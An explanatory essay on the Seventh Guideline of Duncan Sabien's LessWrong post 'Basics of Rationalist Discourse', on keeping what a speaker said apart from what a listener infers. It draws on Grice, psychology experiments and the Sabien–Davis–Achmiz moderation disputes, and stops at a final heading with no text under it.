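# Separating What Someone Said from What It Implies: A Guideline from "Basics of Rationalist Discourse"

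## The guideline and the post it comes from

Under the Seventh Guideline, people who disagree with a statement keep what the speaker said separate from the conclusions they themselves draw from it. If they object to one of those conclusions, they say openly that the inference is their own. Duncan Sabien published the guideline in January 2023 in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a LessWrong essay that lists eleven guidelines for discussion, numbered zero to ten. LessWrong is an internet forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and "rationalists" here are the people who gather there and in the groups around it. In a 2018 workshop, *Manage your personal autopilot*, Sabien introduced himself as curriculum director and chief operating officer of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that runs courses on clear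 thinking. He has also written for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

### What Sabien asks for

Suppose a speaker says A, and a listener thinks B follows from it. If the listener rejects A because they reject B, Sabien says they should "explicitly note that 'A strongly implies B' is a part of your model". A "model" here is a person's working understanding of how things are connected. A listener who describes the inference as part of their model admits that it might be wrong and that the speaker might not share it.

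Sabien names four things that people confuse with what someone said: what it sounds like, what it implies, what it looks like in practice, and what it is tantamount to. He illustrates most of his guidelines by rewriting sample sentences but gives none for the seventh, so the example here is invented. Suppose a councillor tells a town meeting that the library should close on Sundays.

- To one man in the audience it *sounds like* she thinks little of libraries. That is an impression, and it may owe as much to her tone, or to last year's quarrel, as to her sentence.
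- The proposal *implies* fewer paid hours for the staff, provided that nobody moves the Sunday shifts to another day.
- *In practice*, he expects the library to shut altogether, because the last two services that the town "reduced" closed within a year. This is a prediction from experience.
- For people who work Monday to Saturday, he thinks, Sunday closing is *tantamount to* having no library. Here he claims that two different things come to the same for the purposes that matter.

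He may be right about all four, but she has said none of these things, and he would need different evidence for each (her own account of her views, the staff rota, the town's record, the working hours of the people who borrow books). If he stands up and says "So you want to keep working people out of the library", she first has to deny a wish she never expressed. If he instead says he opposes the plan because people who work six days a week could no longer get in, she can answer that inference, perhaps by pointing out that the library stays open late on Thursdays.

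In the post's longer explanation, Sabien adds that the distinction matters most when somebody asks for it, or when making it would help a conversation that is going badly. He grants that speakers do mean to imply things, and he allows listeners to guess at the implication or report how a sentence came across to them, as long as they make clear when they are guessing.

Several other guidelines on the list are closely related to the seventh. In the second, Sabien asks people to separate inferences from observations generally, which includes distinguishing an observation from the conclusion someone draws from it and from their dislike of that conclusion. The seventh applies the same discipline to other people's words. The sixth is to keep considering at least two explanations. The eighth is to let speakers try again when they reply "that isn't what I meant." The tenth is to take the greatest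 care when making claims about what is going on in another person's head.

### Where the list came from

Sabien spent more than a year on drafts, trying to write something like an a priori list of good norms and to predict what various LessWrong readers would object to. The result was too sprawling, and he scrapped it. He then listed thirteen people he considered unusually good rationalist communicators, including Yudkowsky, Julia Galef, Kelsey Piper and Nate Soares, and asked himself what made their way of talking stand out. By his estimate, they do what the guidelines recommend 10 to 1,000 times as often as the general population, and two to ten times as often as the median LessWrong user. On this account, Sabien based his advice on a description of good discussion that already exists.

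Those multiples are Sabien's own judgement. He counted nothing, and he chose the people by taste and the traits by his own reading of them, with no samples of their writing and no check on whether the traits are what makes the writing good. One reader argued in the comments that a newcomer should not accept so strong a claim on so little evidence. Sabien replied that anyone can look at the guidelines and see that they are useful, and that almost nobody in more than 150 comments had disputed the names or the fit. The reader did not find the guidelines self-evident at all, and mentioned bad experiences with one of the thirteen people. Two people on the list had doubts about themselves. One thought their own writing was much stronger on some of the norms than on others, and the other admitted to being very bad at parts of representing other people's views. The thirteen names are therefore weak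 evidence for the Seventh Guideline, which has to rely on Sabien's argument that people often do not notice their own inferences.

Several years earlier, Sabien had posted a five-part pledge on Facebook called "Sabien's Sins", which he reprints in an appendix with seventeen public signatories, himself included. Signatories promise not to summarise an opponent adversarially, which is an early version of the Seventh Guideline. They also promise not to say X while meaning Y when a reasonable person would take X to mean something very different, and not to fault others for reacting to what they said, even if it was not what they meant. This second promise makes the speaker responsible for a good part of the work of figuring out what someone meant, whereas the wording of the Seventh Guideline puts duties only on the listener.

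### What counts as a guideline

Sabien uses "guideline" to mean a place where extra effort is usually worthwhile. The guidelines are approximate, so a person could follow all ten and still argue badly, and breaking one is sometimes right. He compares this to drawing from a bag of mostly red marbles, where the next one may still be green. He treats the guidelines as defaults, and anyone who departs from one should have a specific reason and be willing to discuss it.

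He goes further and claims that if one collected a hundred cases of people actively doing the opposite of what a guideline recommends, most of those people would have some motive other than truth. This is a little at odds with the seventh guideline, since he thinks most people who misstate an opponent's view do so sincerely. The word "actively" may reconcile the two claims, because someone who has not noticed they are making an inference is hardly defying a rule about inferences.

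People can also use a guideline as grounds for a request. If a comment falls short and somebody politely asks for a clearer version, the commenter should by default take the request as friendly, not as an attack or a chore. Sabien supplies sample requests for each guideline. One for the seventh is "Can you point at what I said that made you think I think X?" Another is a complaint about having words put in one's mouth, and the third is a plea to engage with what one actually wrote. None of them sounds especially warm, so much depends on the listener's willingness to hear them as cooperative.

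The Zeroth Guideline is to expect all this to take work. Sabien argues that ordinary incentives don't produce good discussion, so it decays unless people keep putting effort in. He doesn't want every comment to be laborious, and a standard may not be relevant to a given exchange. But if the only obstacle to meeting a standard is that it would take too much energy, he would rather people said nothing. When people object that they would then never speak at all, he often answers "correct, thank you". Under the Seventh Guideline, then, a reader too tired to work out whether A really leads to B should say nothing about B. One commenter thought "do the effortful thing or do nothing" was a bad rule in general because people differ in social skill, and a clumsy request may be the best someone can manage and is better than suffering in silence.

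### Four ideas the guideline draws on

Philosophers distinguished saying from implying long before LessWrong existed. The standard account is Paul Grice's, from his 1967 lectures, part of which appeared in 1975 as *Logic and Conversation*. Grice separated what a speaker says from the "implicature", which is what the speaker conveys without saying it. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the driver concludes that it probably is, because he assumes the passer-by is trying to help and the remark would be pointless if the garage were shut.

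Grice's test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without contradicting themselves. The passer-by, for example, can add "but it may be closed by now." A speaker can't cancel a logical consequence this way, so "she killed the wasp, but it is still alive" is a contradiction.

Sabien's B is broader than Grice's implicature. It includes whatever a speaker meant to convey, as well as consequences that a listener foresees but the speaker never considered. If the councillor says "I don't mean that libraries are unimportant", she has cancelled an implicature, and the matter should end there unless someone doubts her sincerity. But she cannot cancel the effect on people who work six days a week, because that depends on facts about the town rather than on what she meant.

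Cancelling can also fail in practice. A transgender man commented on the post that he sometimes mentions that his sex at birth was female and that in some sense he still identifies as female. People then take him to be claiming that trans women are not female in that sense, sometimes even when he has taken care to say he doesn't mean that.

*Strawmanning* is the usual word for getting this wrong. It means misrepresenting someone's position as something weaker or more extreme, then attacking that version. Many definitions add that the person does this to make the position easier to attack. Sabien rejects that addition because, in his experience, most people who strawman really believe the position is that bad. People still disagree about whether the word implies fault, so one listener may hear "you're strawmanning me" as a correction and another as an accusation of dishonesty.

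In a *motte-and-bailey*, a speaker advances a bold claim ("crime statistics are worthless"), falls back on a modest one when challenged ("statistics can mislead"), and returns to the bold one afterwards. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the manoeuvre in 2005 after a type of medieval castle, whose occupants lived in the pleasant, open bailey and retreated to a cramped tower on a mound, the motte, when attacked. Sabien's ninth guideline forbids the manoeuvre, though he notes that loose use of labels often produces a similar muddle by accident. Under the seventh, he lists feeling the need to defend against a motte-and-bailey as a warning sign that one is about to break that guideline. The two guidelines conflict slightly, because a listener who suspects the manoeuvre has a reason to answer the bold claim even when the speaker is not currently making it.

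The *Ideological Turing Test*, or ITT, tests whether someone understands a view they reject. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011, borrowing the name from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. To pass, a person must describe the view so well that its holders accept the description as their own. Sabien suggests that a speaker who has been misread can ask the critic to try it. A commenter objected that this is a lot to ask, even by the standards of the Zeroth Guideline, because anything better than a strawman may take longer to write than the rest of the discussion.

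### How readers received the post

One of LessWrong's moderators curated the post, giving it extra prominence on the site, and said that it might become a standard reference, but declined to endorse the guidelines as LessWrong's norms. In slightly weaker terms than Sabien's, the moderator said that anyone doing rationalist discourse should know each of these ideas and shift into it at least sometimes. The moderator was also uneasy about the gap between agreeing that the norms are good and agreeing with how Sabien would enforce them.

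The title annoyed some readers. One compared the post to a sign that somebody had put up in a shared garden, with rules that newcomers would assume they had to obey, and would have preferred "I personally think these norms would be neat". Another wanted Sabien's name in the title because the guidelines were not a consensus. Sabien had considered "Duncan's Basics" but decided against it because he believed the list was much closer to an objectively correct description than to one user's opinion, so a modest title would have understated his claim. In *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* (2023), Zack Davis objected to the whole category of "rationalist discourse". Every motor obeys the laws of physics, he argued, but an engineer who spoke of "physicist motors" as a distinct kind would raise doubts about how much physics he knew. Davis also disagreed with Sabien about strawmanning,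 and that dispute does concern the Seventh Guideline.

Readers who disagreed with particular items tended to pick the fifth, on treating other people as fellow truth-seekers, or the tenth, and Sabien acknowledged that there had been decent discussion of both items' weaknesses. One critic of the fifth accepted the first four and the sixth to ninth without reservation. Rob Bensinger, one of the thirteen, found that his own basics differed slightly from Sabien's and wrote a rival list. He kept a version of the seventh but divided it more finely, separating what a person literally said, what he thinks they mean, and what he infers about them as a result.

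Each year, LessWrong's users vote on posts from roughly the year before last, after time has shown which ones lasted. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* ranks *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* tenth (numbered 9, because the list starts at zero) out of 6,264 posts written that year, 662 of which users had nominated. Bensinger's list came 126th and Davis's post on physicist motors 170th. The 408 voters judged each post as a whole, so the result is evidence that the site's regulars valued Sabien's essay, but only weak evidence about any single guideline in it.

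## Sabien's case: people do not notice their own inferences

In *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, Sabien bases his case for the Seventh Guideline on a flaw he sees in the usual definition of strawmanning. The definition's last clause says that a person sets up the worse version of an argument "just so they can then knock it down". Accepting that clause means believing that most people who strawman do so knowingly, or at least that some part of their mind is trying to make the other side look silly.

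Sabien doubts that even 20% of the cases in which he has seen people use the word involve deliberate deception. He kept no count, and judging whether a stranger is sincere means guessing what they are thinking, which is where he asks for the most care in his tenth guideline. The figure also leaves out the middle case of someone who sincerely believes a distorted version because it suits them. Sabien mentions unconscious motives when he explains the definition, but he gives no reason to think they are rare. Still, his argument can hold without the 20% figure, as long as a good many people misstate a view without noticing.

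Scholars of argument also include a purpose in their definition of a straw man, though a milder one. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, requires that somebody misrepresent an opponent's position and that the misrepresentation serve to refute the opponent's views. A sincere misreader could meet both conditions, since they too want to refute what they think they heard. The phrase Sabien attacks goes further because it attributes the misreading to a wish to win.

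### How a listener comes to hear B

Sabien's alternative starts with an inference so familiar that it takes no effort. A listener who has connected A with B many times may hear A, infer B without noticing, and experience this as hearing the speaker say B. They then assume that everyone else, including the speaker, made the same inference. They conclude that the speaker either meant B or is hiding behind the technicality of never having said it.

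The listener replies to B and thinks the reply is on topic. The speaker, who said only A, takes it as an attack on something they never claimed, and protests. The listener sees the protest as a dodge. Each now thinks the other misbehaved first. Under his fifth guideline, Sabien says this gets worse when people retaliate immediately, because the other side often thinks they started it. He recommends giving people one or two more chances than feels natural, because he thinks misunderstandings and small lapses are far more common than real bad faith.

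He thinks the same thing happens in ordinary perception. People looking at a fish take in patches of shifting light, match them to their idea of a fish, and believe that they simply saw one. They also believe they can see that somebody is "being nice", although that judgment draws on a good deal of past experience. Conversation has the added problem that different people find different things obvious. Sabien points out that LessWrong's users come from many cultures and can't count on sharing background assumptions.

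### Turning one attack into three claims

The remedy is to split the objection, following the second guideline, into "I saw A", "I think A implies B" and "I don't like B", so that people can discuss each part separately.

In an invented example, a mother at a parents' evening says the school should stop setting homework for its two youngest classes. A father replies, "So you don't mind if the slow readers never catch up." She can do little except say that she does mind. If he had followed the guideline, he would have made three claims, and she could have answered any of them.

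- "You said the school should stop setting homework for the two youngest classes." Here she can correct A. Perhaps she was thinking of worksheets and would keep the book that children take home to read.
- "I think the slow readers would then fall behind for good, because a lot of parents only read with their children when the school tells them to." Here she can deny the link. Perhaps the teachers already hear every child read each day, and that is enough.
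- "I object to any plan that leaves children behind for good." She may share the objection and drop her proposal. Or she can accept B and defend it, if she thinks that calmer evenings for sixty families are worth a few weak readers.

The word "because" in the middle claim introduces a reason she can examine. Without it, she could only say that she doesn't see the connection. By discussing the reason, the two of them may discover that they disagree only about what parents do in the evenings, which a teacher could probably tell them.

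Spelling out the link also shows how long it is. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose the father's worry depends on three inferences, and he thinks each is 80% likely given the one before:

1. Without homework, parents will read less with their children.
2. If parents read less, the slow readers will fall behind.
3. If they fall behind at six, they will stay behind.

The probability of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%. Each step felt like a safe bet, but the whole chain is only slightly more likely than not to hold, and with five such steps the probability would fall to about 33%. This is the chance of reaching B by one particular route. Slow readers might fall behind for other reasons, including some that apply equally with homework, so the father's objection depends on how much the proposal *raises* the chance of B. Sabien's sixth guideline includes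 a sample request for this kind of estimate, in which the listener is asked whether A is "literally tantamount to B" or leads to it, say, 51% of the time.

### Catching a step that nobody noticed

There is an awkward gap in all this. A listener who really seems to have heard B can't label the inference as their own, because as far as they know they haven't made one. They need a signal from somewhere else, and Sabien offers a list of feelings that people may have when they are about to break the guideline:

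- outrage, or a sense of being offended, insulted or attacked;
- irritation at the other person's sneakiness or disingenuousness;
- the need to defend against a motte-and-bailey.

The last two warning signs follow from Sabien's account. If the father believes that the mother implied B and is now hiding it, he will think her sneaky. When she says "I only said A", she will seem to be retreating to a claim that is easier to defend, even if she never made the stronger one. But people also feel outraged by outrageous remarks and irritated by people who really are sneaky, and Sabien has no data on how often these feelings accompany a misreading. The feelings are therefore little more than a reason to reread the sentence before replying. People can also misread a sentence while calm, and the father may have been in an excellent mood. A warning sign from the second guideline's list would suit him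 better, the thought that everybody knows X implies Y.

The speaker can also help the listener notice an inference. Sabien suggests three requests for the seventh guideline. Two of them, objecting to having words put in one's mouth and asking the listener to engage with what one wrote, mainly tell the listener that something has gone wrong. The third, asking him to point at the words that gave him the impression, is more useful because it sends him back to the text. He may find the words, which shows the speaker how her sentence came across, or he may fail to find them and realize that he made an inference.

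Speakers can jump to conclusions too, since "You're strawmanning me" is an inference about the listener. Under the sixth guideline, Sabien rewrites that complaint in stages. In the final version, the speaker admits they can't tell strawmanning from a breakdown in communication, and offers a best guess about how the listener interpreted a particular phrase.

### What people remember hearing

Psychologists have tested something close to Sabien's claim and found that people do mistake implications for statements, at least in memory. In *Can we learn from errors?*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022) showed 120 students in Lisbon thirty short sentences such as "The baby stayed awake all night". After a five-minute distraction, half of the students tried to complete the sentences from prompts such as "The baby ____ all night". They gave the implication ("cried") for 61 to 64% of the sentences,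 and the original wording or a synonym for only 23 to 29%. The researchers counted an answer as an implication if the original sentence could go on to deny it without contradiction, as in "stayed awake all night but did not cry", which is more or less Grice's test of cancelling.

The experiment also bears on Sabien's requests. Some of the students who filled in the gaps saw the original sentence immediately after each answer. In a final test, they recalled 95% of the sentences they had earlier replaced with an implication, against 5% for students who had seen no correction. Other students had only read wrong answers that supposedly came from an earlier participant, and for them the same correction worked 63% of the time. So showing people the actual words soon after they get them wrong helps a good deal, and it seems to help most when the mistake is their own.

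Maraver and colleagues ran a second experiment online with another 120 people. At the end, participants who received no correction still gave the implication for about 65% of the sentences. *On the Rhetorical Effectiveness of Implicit Meaning* reports a similar finding from 2016, in which Drai and de Saussure showed that implied messages leave much the same traces in memory as explicit ones.

The 61 to 64% error rate can't be carried over to online argument. The Lisbon team started with sixty sentences and kept the thirty that most often produced the error, so the rate is far higher than one would expect in ordinary reading. The students also worked from memory, whereas a forum commenter can scroll up and reread. Finally, Sabien's claim is about the moment of hearing, but a student who read the sentence correctly and misremembered it five minutes later would have given the same wrong answer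 as one who misread it.

The 95% figure may also overstate how well the remedy works. Nobody in Lisbon cared whether the baby cried, so nobody had a reason to resist the correction. But a commenter who detests B might look at the quoted A and say, "Exactly, that's what I'm objecting to."

Some other experiments seem at first to count against Sabien. Schumann reports that participants in her earlier studies easily spotted straw men and agreed less with the people who used them. In one of those studies, Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) found that people judged a straw man more acceptable when it echoed what the speaker had said explicitly than when it echoed what the speaker had implied. If that holds generally, onlookers are least tolerant of the mistake the Seventh Guideline is about.

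But these participants were judging a disagreement between other people. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) explains that nothing in a straw man has to be wrong in itself, so people can see the fault only by comparing it with a more accurate understanding of the original. An onlooker can do this, but a listener who has misunderstood the original has no better understanding to compare with. The results are so far compatible with Sabien's account, and they suggest that a third party will often be the best person to ask, "Is that what she said?"

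### What the speaker owes

Sabien allows listeners to guess at an implication if they make clear that they are guessing, so the father could have said, "It sounds like you think reading at home doesn't matter. Is that right?" The mother could then have corrected him.

A less scrupulous speaker could exploit the rule by hinting at B, waiting for someone to object, and then complaining that she never said it. In MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, the philosopher Sam Berstler observes that people can say "That's not what I meant" and get away with it even when everyone can see they are lying. In the article's example, colleagues infer from an employee's remark that Brad is to blame for something. If anyone asks, she can claim she was only commenting on the firm in general.

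The earlier pledge, "Sabien's Sins", has a clause that applies to this employee. Under the heading "Hiding in the grey", signatories promise not to "play innocent" about the obvious meanings or ramifications of their words. They also promise to attend to context and to be open about whether they want a claim taken by itself ("decoupling") or together with its associations and likely effects ("contextualising"). They may take back what they said and try again, as long as they admit it. The pledge doesn't require them to put up forever with people who use the letter of the rules against their spirit. Sabien reprints all this mostly as a "historical curiosity". No guideline in the newer list tells speakers to own up to what they obviously implied, though the ninth, on motte-and-bailey, comes closest.

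In experiments, ordinary people side with the pledge to a considerable extent. *Commitment and communication* (Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies of broken promises with North American adults. In one scene, a host invites James to a lunch and tells him every guest must bring food. James says "Sure, I'll be there!" but brings nothing. In a second version he also says "I'll bring some food", and in a third he says it even though the host has made clear there will be plenty.

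Across this scene and a similar one about proofreading a thesis, 294 participants were about as reluctant to rely on the speaker again when he had only implied the promise as when he had spoken it. They were much more forgiving if nobody had needed him to keep it. They were slightly less willing to say that he had *broken a promise* when he had only implied one. The third study, with 310 people, gave mixed results. In a comic strip about fetching umbrellas, participants thought an apology was more appropriate when the speaker had said "two umbrellas" aloud, but in a video about a laptop left unattended, the wording made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that speakers are answerable for what they mean, especially when both sides know the listener will act on it. The umbrella result suggests that explicit words sometimes count for more.

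Denying the implication afterwards helps a speaker less than one might expect from Berstler's remark. In *Communication and deniability*, Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023) gave each of 507 people one of four stories. In one, Thelma asks Tommy where he has been, and he answers, "Sorry, I went to the laundry room." She later learns he spent the afternoon with a new student, Sara. In some versions, Tommy then insists he only meant he was helping Sara with the washing machine.

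This denial made no significant difference to how much people blamed him, but his motive did. When the speaker had a reason to mislead (Thelma was Tommy's girlfriend in one version and his sister in the other), the odds of a harsher rating were 1.86 times as high. In a second experiment, with 752 people, the denial did make participants more likely to accept the speaker's alternative account of what he had meant. The researchers suspect that some participants still disbelieved him but felt they lacked the evidence to contradict him. A denial seems able to change the agreed meaning of a remark without reducing the blame, although a speaker whose hint was fainter than Tommy's might be blamed less.

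The James and Tommy examples are poor models for an argument on a forum. Their listeners wanted to know what they would do or had done, and each man knew the answer. The participants were spectators with no opinion to protect. In the homework dispute, B is a forecast about other people's children, and the mother may never have considered it, so it would be strange to hold her to it as a host holds James to a salad. If the forecast is good, she ought to answer it, but the father has to argue for it first.

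Whether the listener's duty and the speaker's duty are compatible depends on who decides which meanings are obvious. The pledge appeals to what "a reasonable person employing common sense" would understand, a standard that works among friends planning a lunch but less well among strangers from several countries. On Sabien's own account, people who misread a statement also feel strongly that its implication is obvious. People can easily apply both rules to themselves. The speaker considers what readers will hear before posting, and the listener checks what the speaker wrote before replying. The rules work much less well as accusations. If the mother says "You're putting words in my mouth" and the father says "You're playing innocent", each is appealing to a rule that Sabien wrote, and neither rule settles which of them is right.

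## The critics' case: who decides whether a summary is fair

Within weeks of publishing his guidelines, Sabien got into the kind of dispute that the Seventh Guideline should prevent. Zack Davis's *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting* (2023) had attacked the Fifth Guideline. Davis argued that debaters get closer to the truth by finding where others are wrong, much as traders profit from mistaken prices, so it makes little sense to aim for "convergence" or to care whether an opponent is cooperative.

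Davis cited the Seventh Guideline by number and tried to follow it. He warned that he was extrapolating a fair amount from the text, and that his objections might not apply if Sabien meant something different by "defection", "bad faith" or "collaborative". So he answered that he didn't know what the words meant, rather than that Sabien's explanation was wrong. The warning came late in the essay and covered only those terms. Earlier, Davis had said he thought the guideline "importantly wrong", without warning that he was extrapolating.

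Sabien had suggested a way to respond to someone who falls short of the Fifth Guideline, which was to say you get the sense that they aren't treating you as a cooperative partner and ask if that's true. Davis imagined a blunt man who answers yes, because he thinks the other person's arguments are bad and wants to refute them in public, partly to educate onlookers and partly to raise his own status at the other's expense. "I suppose", Davis wrote, that such a person would not be engaging in the collaborative truth-seeking the guidelines keep mentioning. Sabien replied that the man broke none of the guidelines. He said Davis's paragraph showed that Davis could not pass the Ideological Turing Test for the post and was objecting to a strawman of his own making.

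Davis inferred from the text of the Fifth Guideline that the blunt man falls short of it, and he marked the inference as his own with "I suppose", as the Seventh Guideline asks. Sabien complained that the inference was false, and marking an inference as your own doesn't answer that complaint. But it was an easy inference to make, since the man admits to the very thing the sample request asks about. Perhaps Sabien thought that someone who openly departs from a default and gives his reasons hasn't broken it, but that is a guess. A few hours later Davis asked him why the man wasn't violating the Fifth Guideline, and Davis had received no answer when he published a full reply on 3 February 2023.

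### Davis's reply: a critic answers the text

Sabien had said it was important to him that people understand Davis was not actually responding to him. Davis answered that he had responded to the published text, and that he had no access to Sabien's private beliefs and claimed no authority on them. If he had misread the text's ordinary English meaning, he wanted readers to explain how, downvote his misreadings and suggest edits.

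Davis thinks an author who accuses a critic of strawmanning should quote the critic and show how the passage misrepresents the original, clearly enough to convince the median LessWrong reader. He gave an example from an older dispute, in which a blogger called Ozy said that Davis wanted to define gender by psychology. To call that a strawman, Davis would point out that his post never proposed such a definition, and that one paragraph had already answered the objection Ozy based on it.

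Davis set the bar this high because he took "strawmanning" to mean a misreading that is the critic's fault. An author can say "you've misunderstood me" without giving reasons, since authors know their own ideas best. Davis found it awkward that he would sometimes say "I think he's lying, but I can't prove it", but under his own rule could never say the same about strawmanning.

He also thought Sabien was suggesting that a critic must pass the ITT before a criticism counts as a reply, though he said repeatedly that he might be wrong about this. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* does not require this. It says a misread speaker can ask a critic to try the test, so the objection applies more to Sabien's comments about Davis than to the Seventh Guideline.

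Davis could see the case for requiring critics to summarize a view to its author's satisfaction before criticizing it, since two people can't debate a proposition until they agree what it is. But he thought critics can surprisingly often find a flaw in a view without understanding it as finely as its author does. Sometimes his own writing was bad because his ideas were bad, and he needed people to be able to tell him. The requirement would also let an author put off any criticism by never being satisfied.

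How much understanding a critic needs probably depends on the criticism. A critic can find an addition error in a bridge's budget without knowing why the author wants the bridge, but a critic who says the author's reasons contradict each other should be able to state them.

Davis has since gone further. The title of a January 2024 essay of his includes "ITT-Passing Is Niche", and in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) he argues that doing well on the test isn't an argument either. A professor of comparative religion could probably describe Islam better than most atheists can, but that doesn't show that atheism is false. Davis was answering LessWrong moderator Vaniver, who had said he could usually see what Davis's side meant, while they rarely saw the criticism of it. Vaniver replied that he had used the test only to ask which view includes the other, and agreed that this didn't make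 his own view correct. He also complained, in effect, of strawmanning, saying Davis had turned the moderators' charges into something "different and more base".

### When the accuser can't show it

One commenter rejected the idea that a true accusation should be easy to demonstrate. Showing a stranger exactly how one long essay misrepresents another is hard work, and if true accusations often go unproved, a lack of proof is only weak evidence that an accusation is false.

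Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose half of all accusations of strawmanning are true, and nobody can prove a false one. If accusers can prove 90% of the true ones, an unproved accusation has about a 9% chance of being true (0.05 out of 0.55). If they can prove only 30%, the chance is about 41% (0.35 out of 0.85).

The commenter added that an accuser may be relying on a pattern across years of conversations, some of them no longer online, and was almost certain that Sabien and Davis's history was a factor. Such a pattern can justify the accuser's confidence, but it gives an onlooker much less evidence and can't show that this particular summary was wrong.

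Two months after Davis's reply, a LessWrong user called gjm supplied roughly the evidence Davis had asked for. In *On "aiming for convergence on truth"* (2023), gjm quoted Sabien's explanation that two people who disagree should each "try to see more of what's true" and not try to meet each other. In gjm's view, Sabien wanted people to aim for the truth and expect to end up closer together as a result, and Davis had misunderstood him.

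Davis picked out the same passage when he imagined himself as a lawyer arguing Sabien's side. He thought it would count against him only if he had ignored the words "on truth", but his complaint had been that "for convergence" added nothing. He conceded that quoting the passage might have made his essay clearer. A quotation narrows this sort of dispute but doesn't always end it, since both men knew which sentence mattered and still disagreed about whether Davis had been fair to it.

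Something similar happened with *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*. In the discussion under his *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads* (2023), Raymond Arnold, another moderator, said he thought the essay was somehow strawmanning, though it had useful ideas. Davis asked what, specifically, he had got wrong.

Without waiting for an answer, Davis searched his own essay for the most likely passages. He found the jibe about how much physics an engineer really knows, and his remark that other communities would call one of Bensinger's recommendations "concern trolling", which means pretending to share a group's aims to undermine it. He argued that neither counted, because an insult doesn't misreport what anyone said, and readers would know that Bensinger wouldn't use that label for himself. Arnold replied that he had mainly meant that the case was too minor for moderators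 to act on.

In the same discussion, Sabien said that "What specifically did it get wrong?" was a perfectly reasonable question that he would normally have answered patiently and at length. He hadn't done so this time because Davis had been quick to misunderstand the essay, in ways that Sabien thought excessively rude and that Davis had since publicly retracted. Sabien said he had an answer but wasn't sure it was worth writing out months later.

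### Achmiz's alternative: ask

Said Achmiz, who built GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, favoured the simpler rule that readers who don't know what an author means should ask rather than guess.

This view has merit, because a guess introduces a B that the author may never have thought of, and even a carefully labeled guess invites little more than a yes or a no. One commenter, who had suggested a meaning for another user's word "authenticity", came to prefer Achmiz's question, "What do you mean by authenticity here?" It let the author explain in his own terms, without attributing a meaning to him.

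Asking is also fairer than accusing. In Davis's example, an author mentions having heard of some awful real-world cases, and Achmiz asks the author to cite a few. Achmiz may well suspect that there aren't any, but "I think you're bluffing" would be unjust to an author who has examples and could give them if asked.

A reader who refuses to fill in gaps can improve the writing, too. Davis once spent months on a post, and commenters misread its conclusion. He emailed Achmiz to explain what he had meant, and Achmiz kept finding the rewrite confusing until Davis cut an analogy he was very fond of. A more charitable friend would have worked out what he meant and left the passage unclear for everybody else.

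The rule's weakness is that people ask only when they know they are unsure. If Sabien is right that a listener can infer B and experience it as hearing B, that listener will see no reason to ask.

LessWrong's moderators had a different objection, that Achmiz demanded more interpretive labour than he gave. In 2018 they warned him that they would suspend him for a month if he had another long exchange spent mainly asking a writer for such labour without offering the same in return. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, explained the complaint in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). His best guess is that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it. The critic can leave at any time, but readers may think less of an author who doesn't reply. Achmiz had written in 2020 that authors must always answer simple requests for definitions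 or examples, and that readers should assume those who don't are ignorant.

Davis thinks this quotation is misleading. Achmiz explained the same day that someone else could answer, or that the author could answer in later work, and in 2023 he told people to downvote and ignore comments they thought unproductive, including his own. As for the effort, Davis replies that checking a claim is often easier than producing one, and that an honest author benefits when a question exposes a flaw.

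Achmiz's questions clearly did some harm, but nobody knows how much. Neither side has measured much, and the fivefold ratio is a guess. Habryka named several authors whom he believed Achmiz had discouraged from using the site, and Davis looked into two of them, Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and remembered no personal experience of him, but had heard that he was confrontational. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive". Habryka said he had discussed Achmiz with both men. Alexander didn't remember the conversation but said he basically trusted Habryka. Davis also lists five authors who complained in public, including Sabien, who had withheld a post from LessWrong because of Achmiz.

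### What the moderators would enforce

Sabien wanted moderators to make sure mischaracterisations were corrected quickly, within about a day by Arnold's account. In April 2023, after Sabien and Achmiz had quarrelled across several threads, Arnold wrote that the moderators considered strawmanning bad but did not expect to intervene in most individual cases. He recommended a strong downvote and a single comment saying that the claim seems false. He said that moderators had limited time, and that he hadn't seen anyone except Sabien argue that this problem deserved such high priority.

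One user, Vladimir Nesov, was alarmed that moderators would aspire to a policy against strawmanning. He thought that whether something is a strawman was "hopelessly muddled in practice", and that only open discussion could settle it. He argued that a moderator who ruled on it would be ruling on a matter of fact, and might as well rule on how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Arnold replied that he didn't want a policy with penalties. He wanted moderators who notice a strawman to say so as ordinary participants, with no special authority.

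Critics also complained about Sabien's conduct. LessWrong lets authors block users from commenting on their posts. Sabien had blocked Davis before publishing the guidelines, and he later blocked Achmiz. When somebody proposed the guidelines as a standard for the whole site, Achmiz objected that a post shouldn't set standards if some users in good standing can't discuss it there. Arnold agreed that posts pushing site-wide norms should be an exception to authors' usual control over who can comment. Sabien explained that part of an early draft had accidentally become public, that Davis had responded with "This is insane", and that he didn't want a repeat.

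The block made the Seventh Guideline harder to follow, since Davis couldn't ask under the post what Sabien had meant. But he could ask under his own essay, where Sabien had commented, so the block doesn't explain why his question got no reply.

Arnold's ruling suspended both Sabien and Achmiz until they negotiated terms with the moderators. Achmiz was then limited to three comments per post per week for three months. In 2025 Habryka banned him from LessWrong for three years. Habryka said the case for the ban did not rest on the dispute with Sabien, in which he found Achmiz's bad behaviour more understandable than usual.

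### The cruxes, and what would settle them

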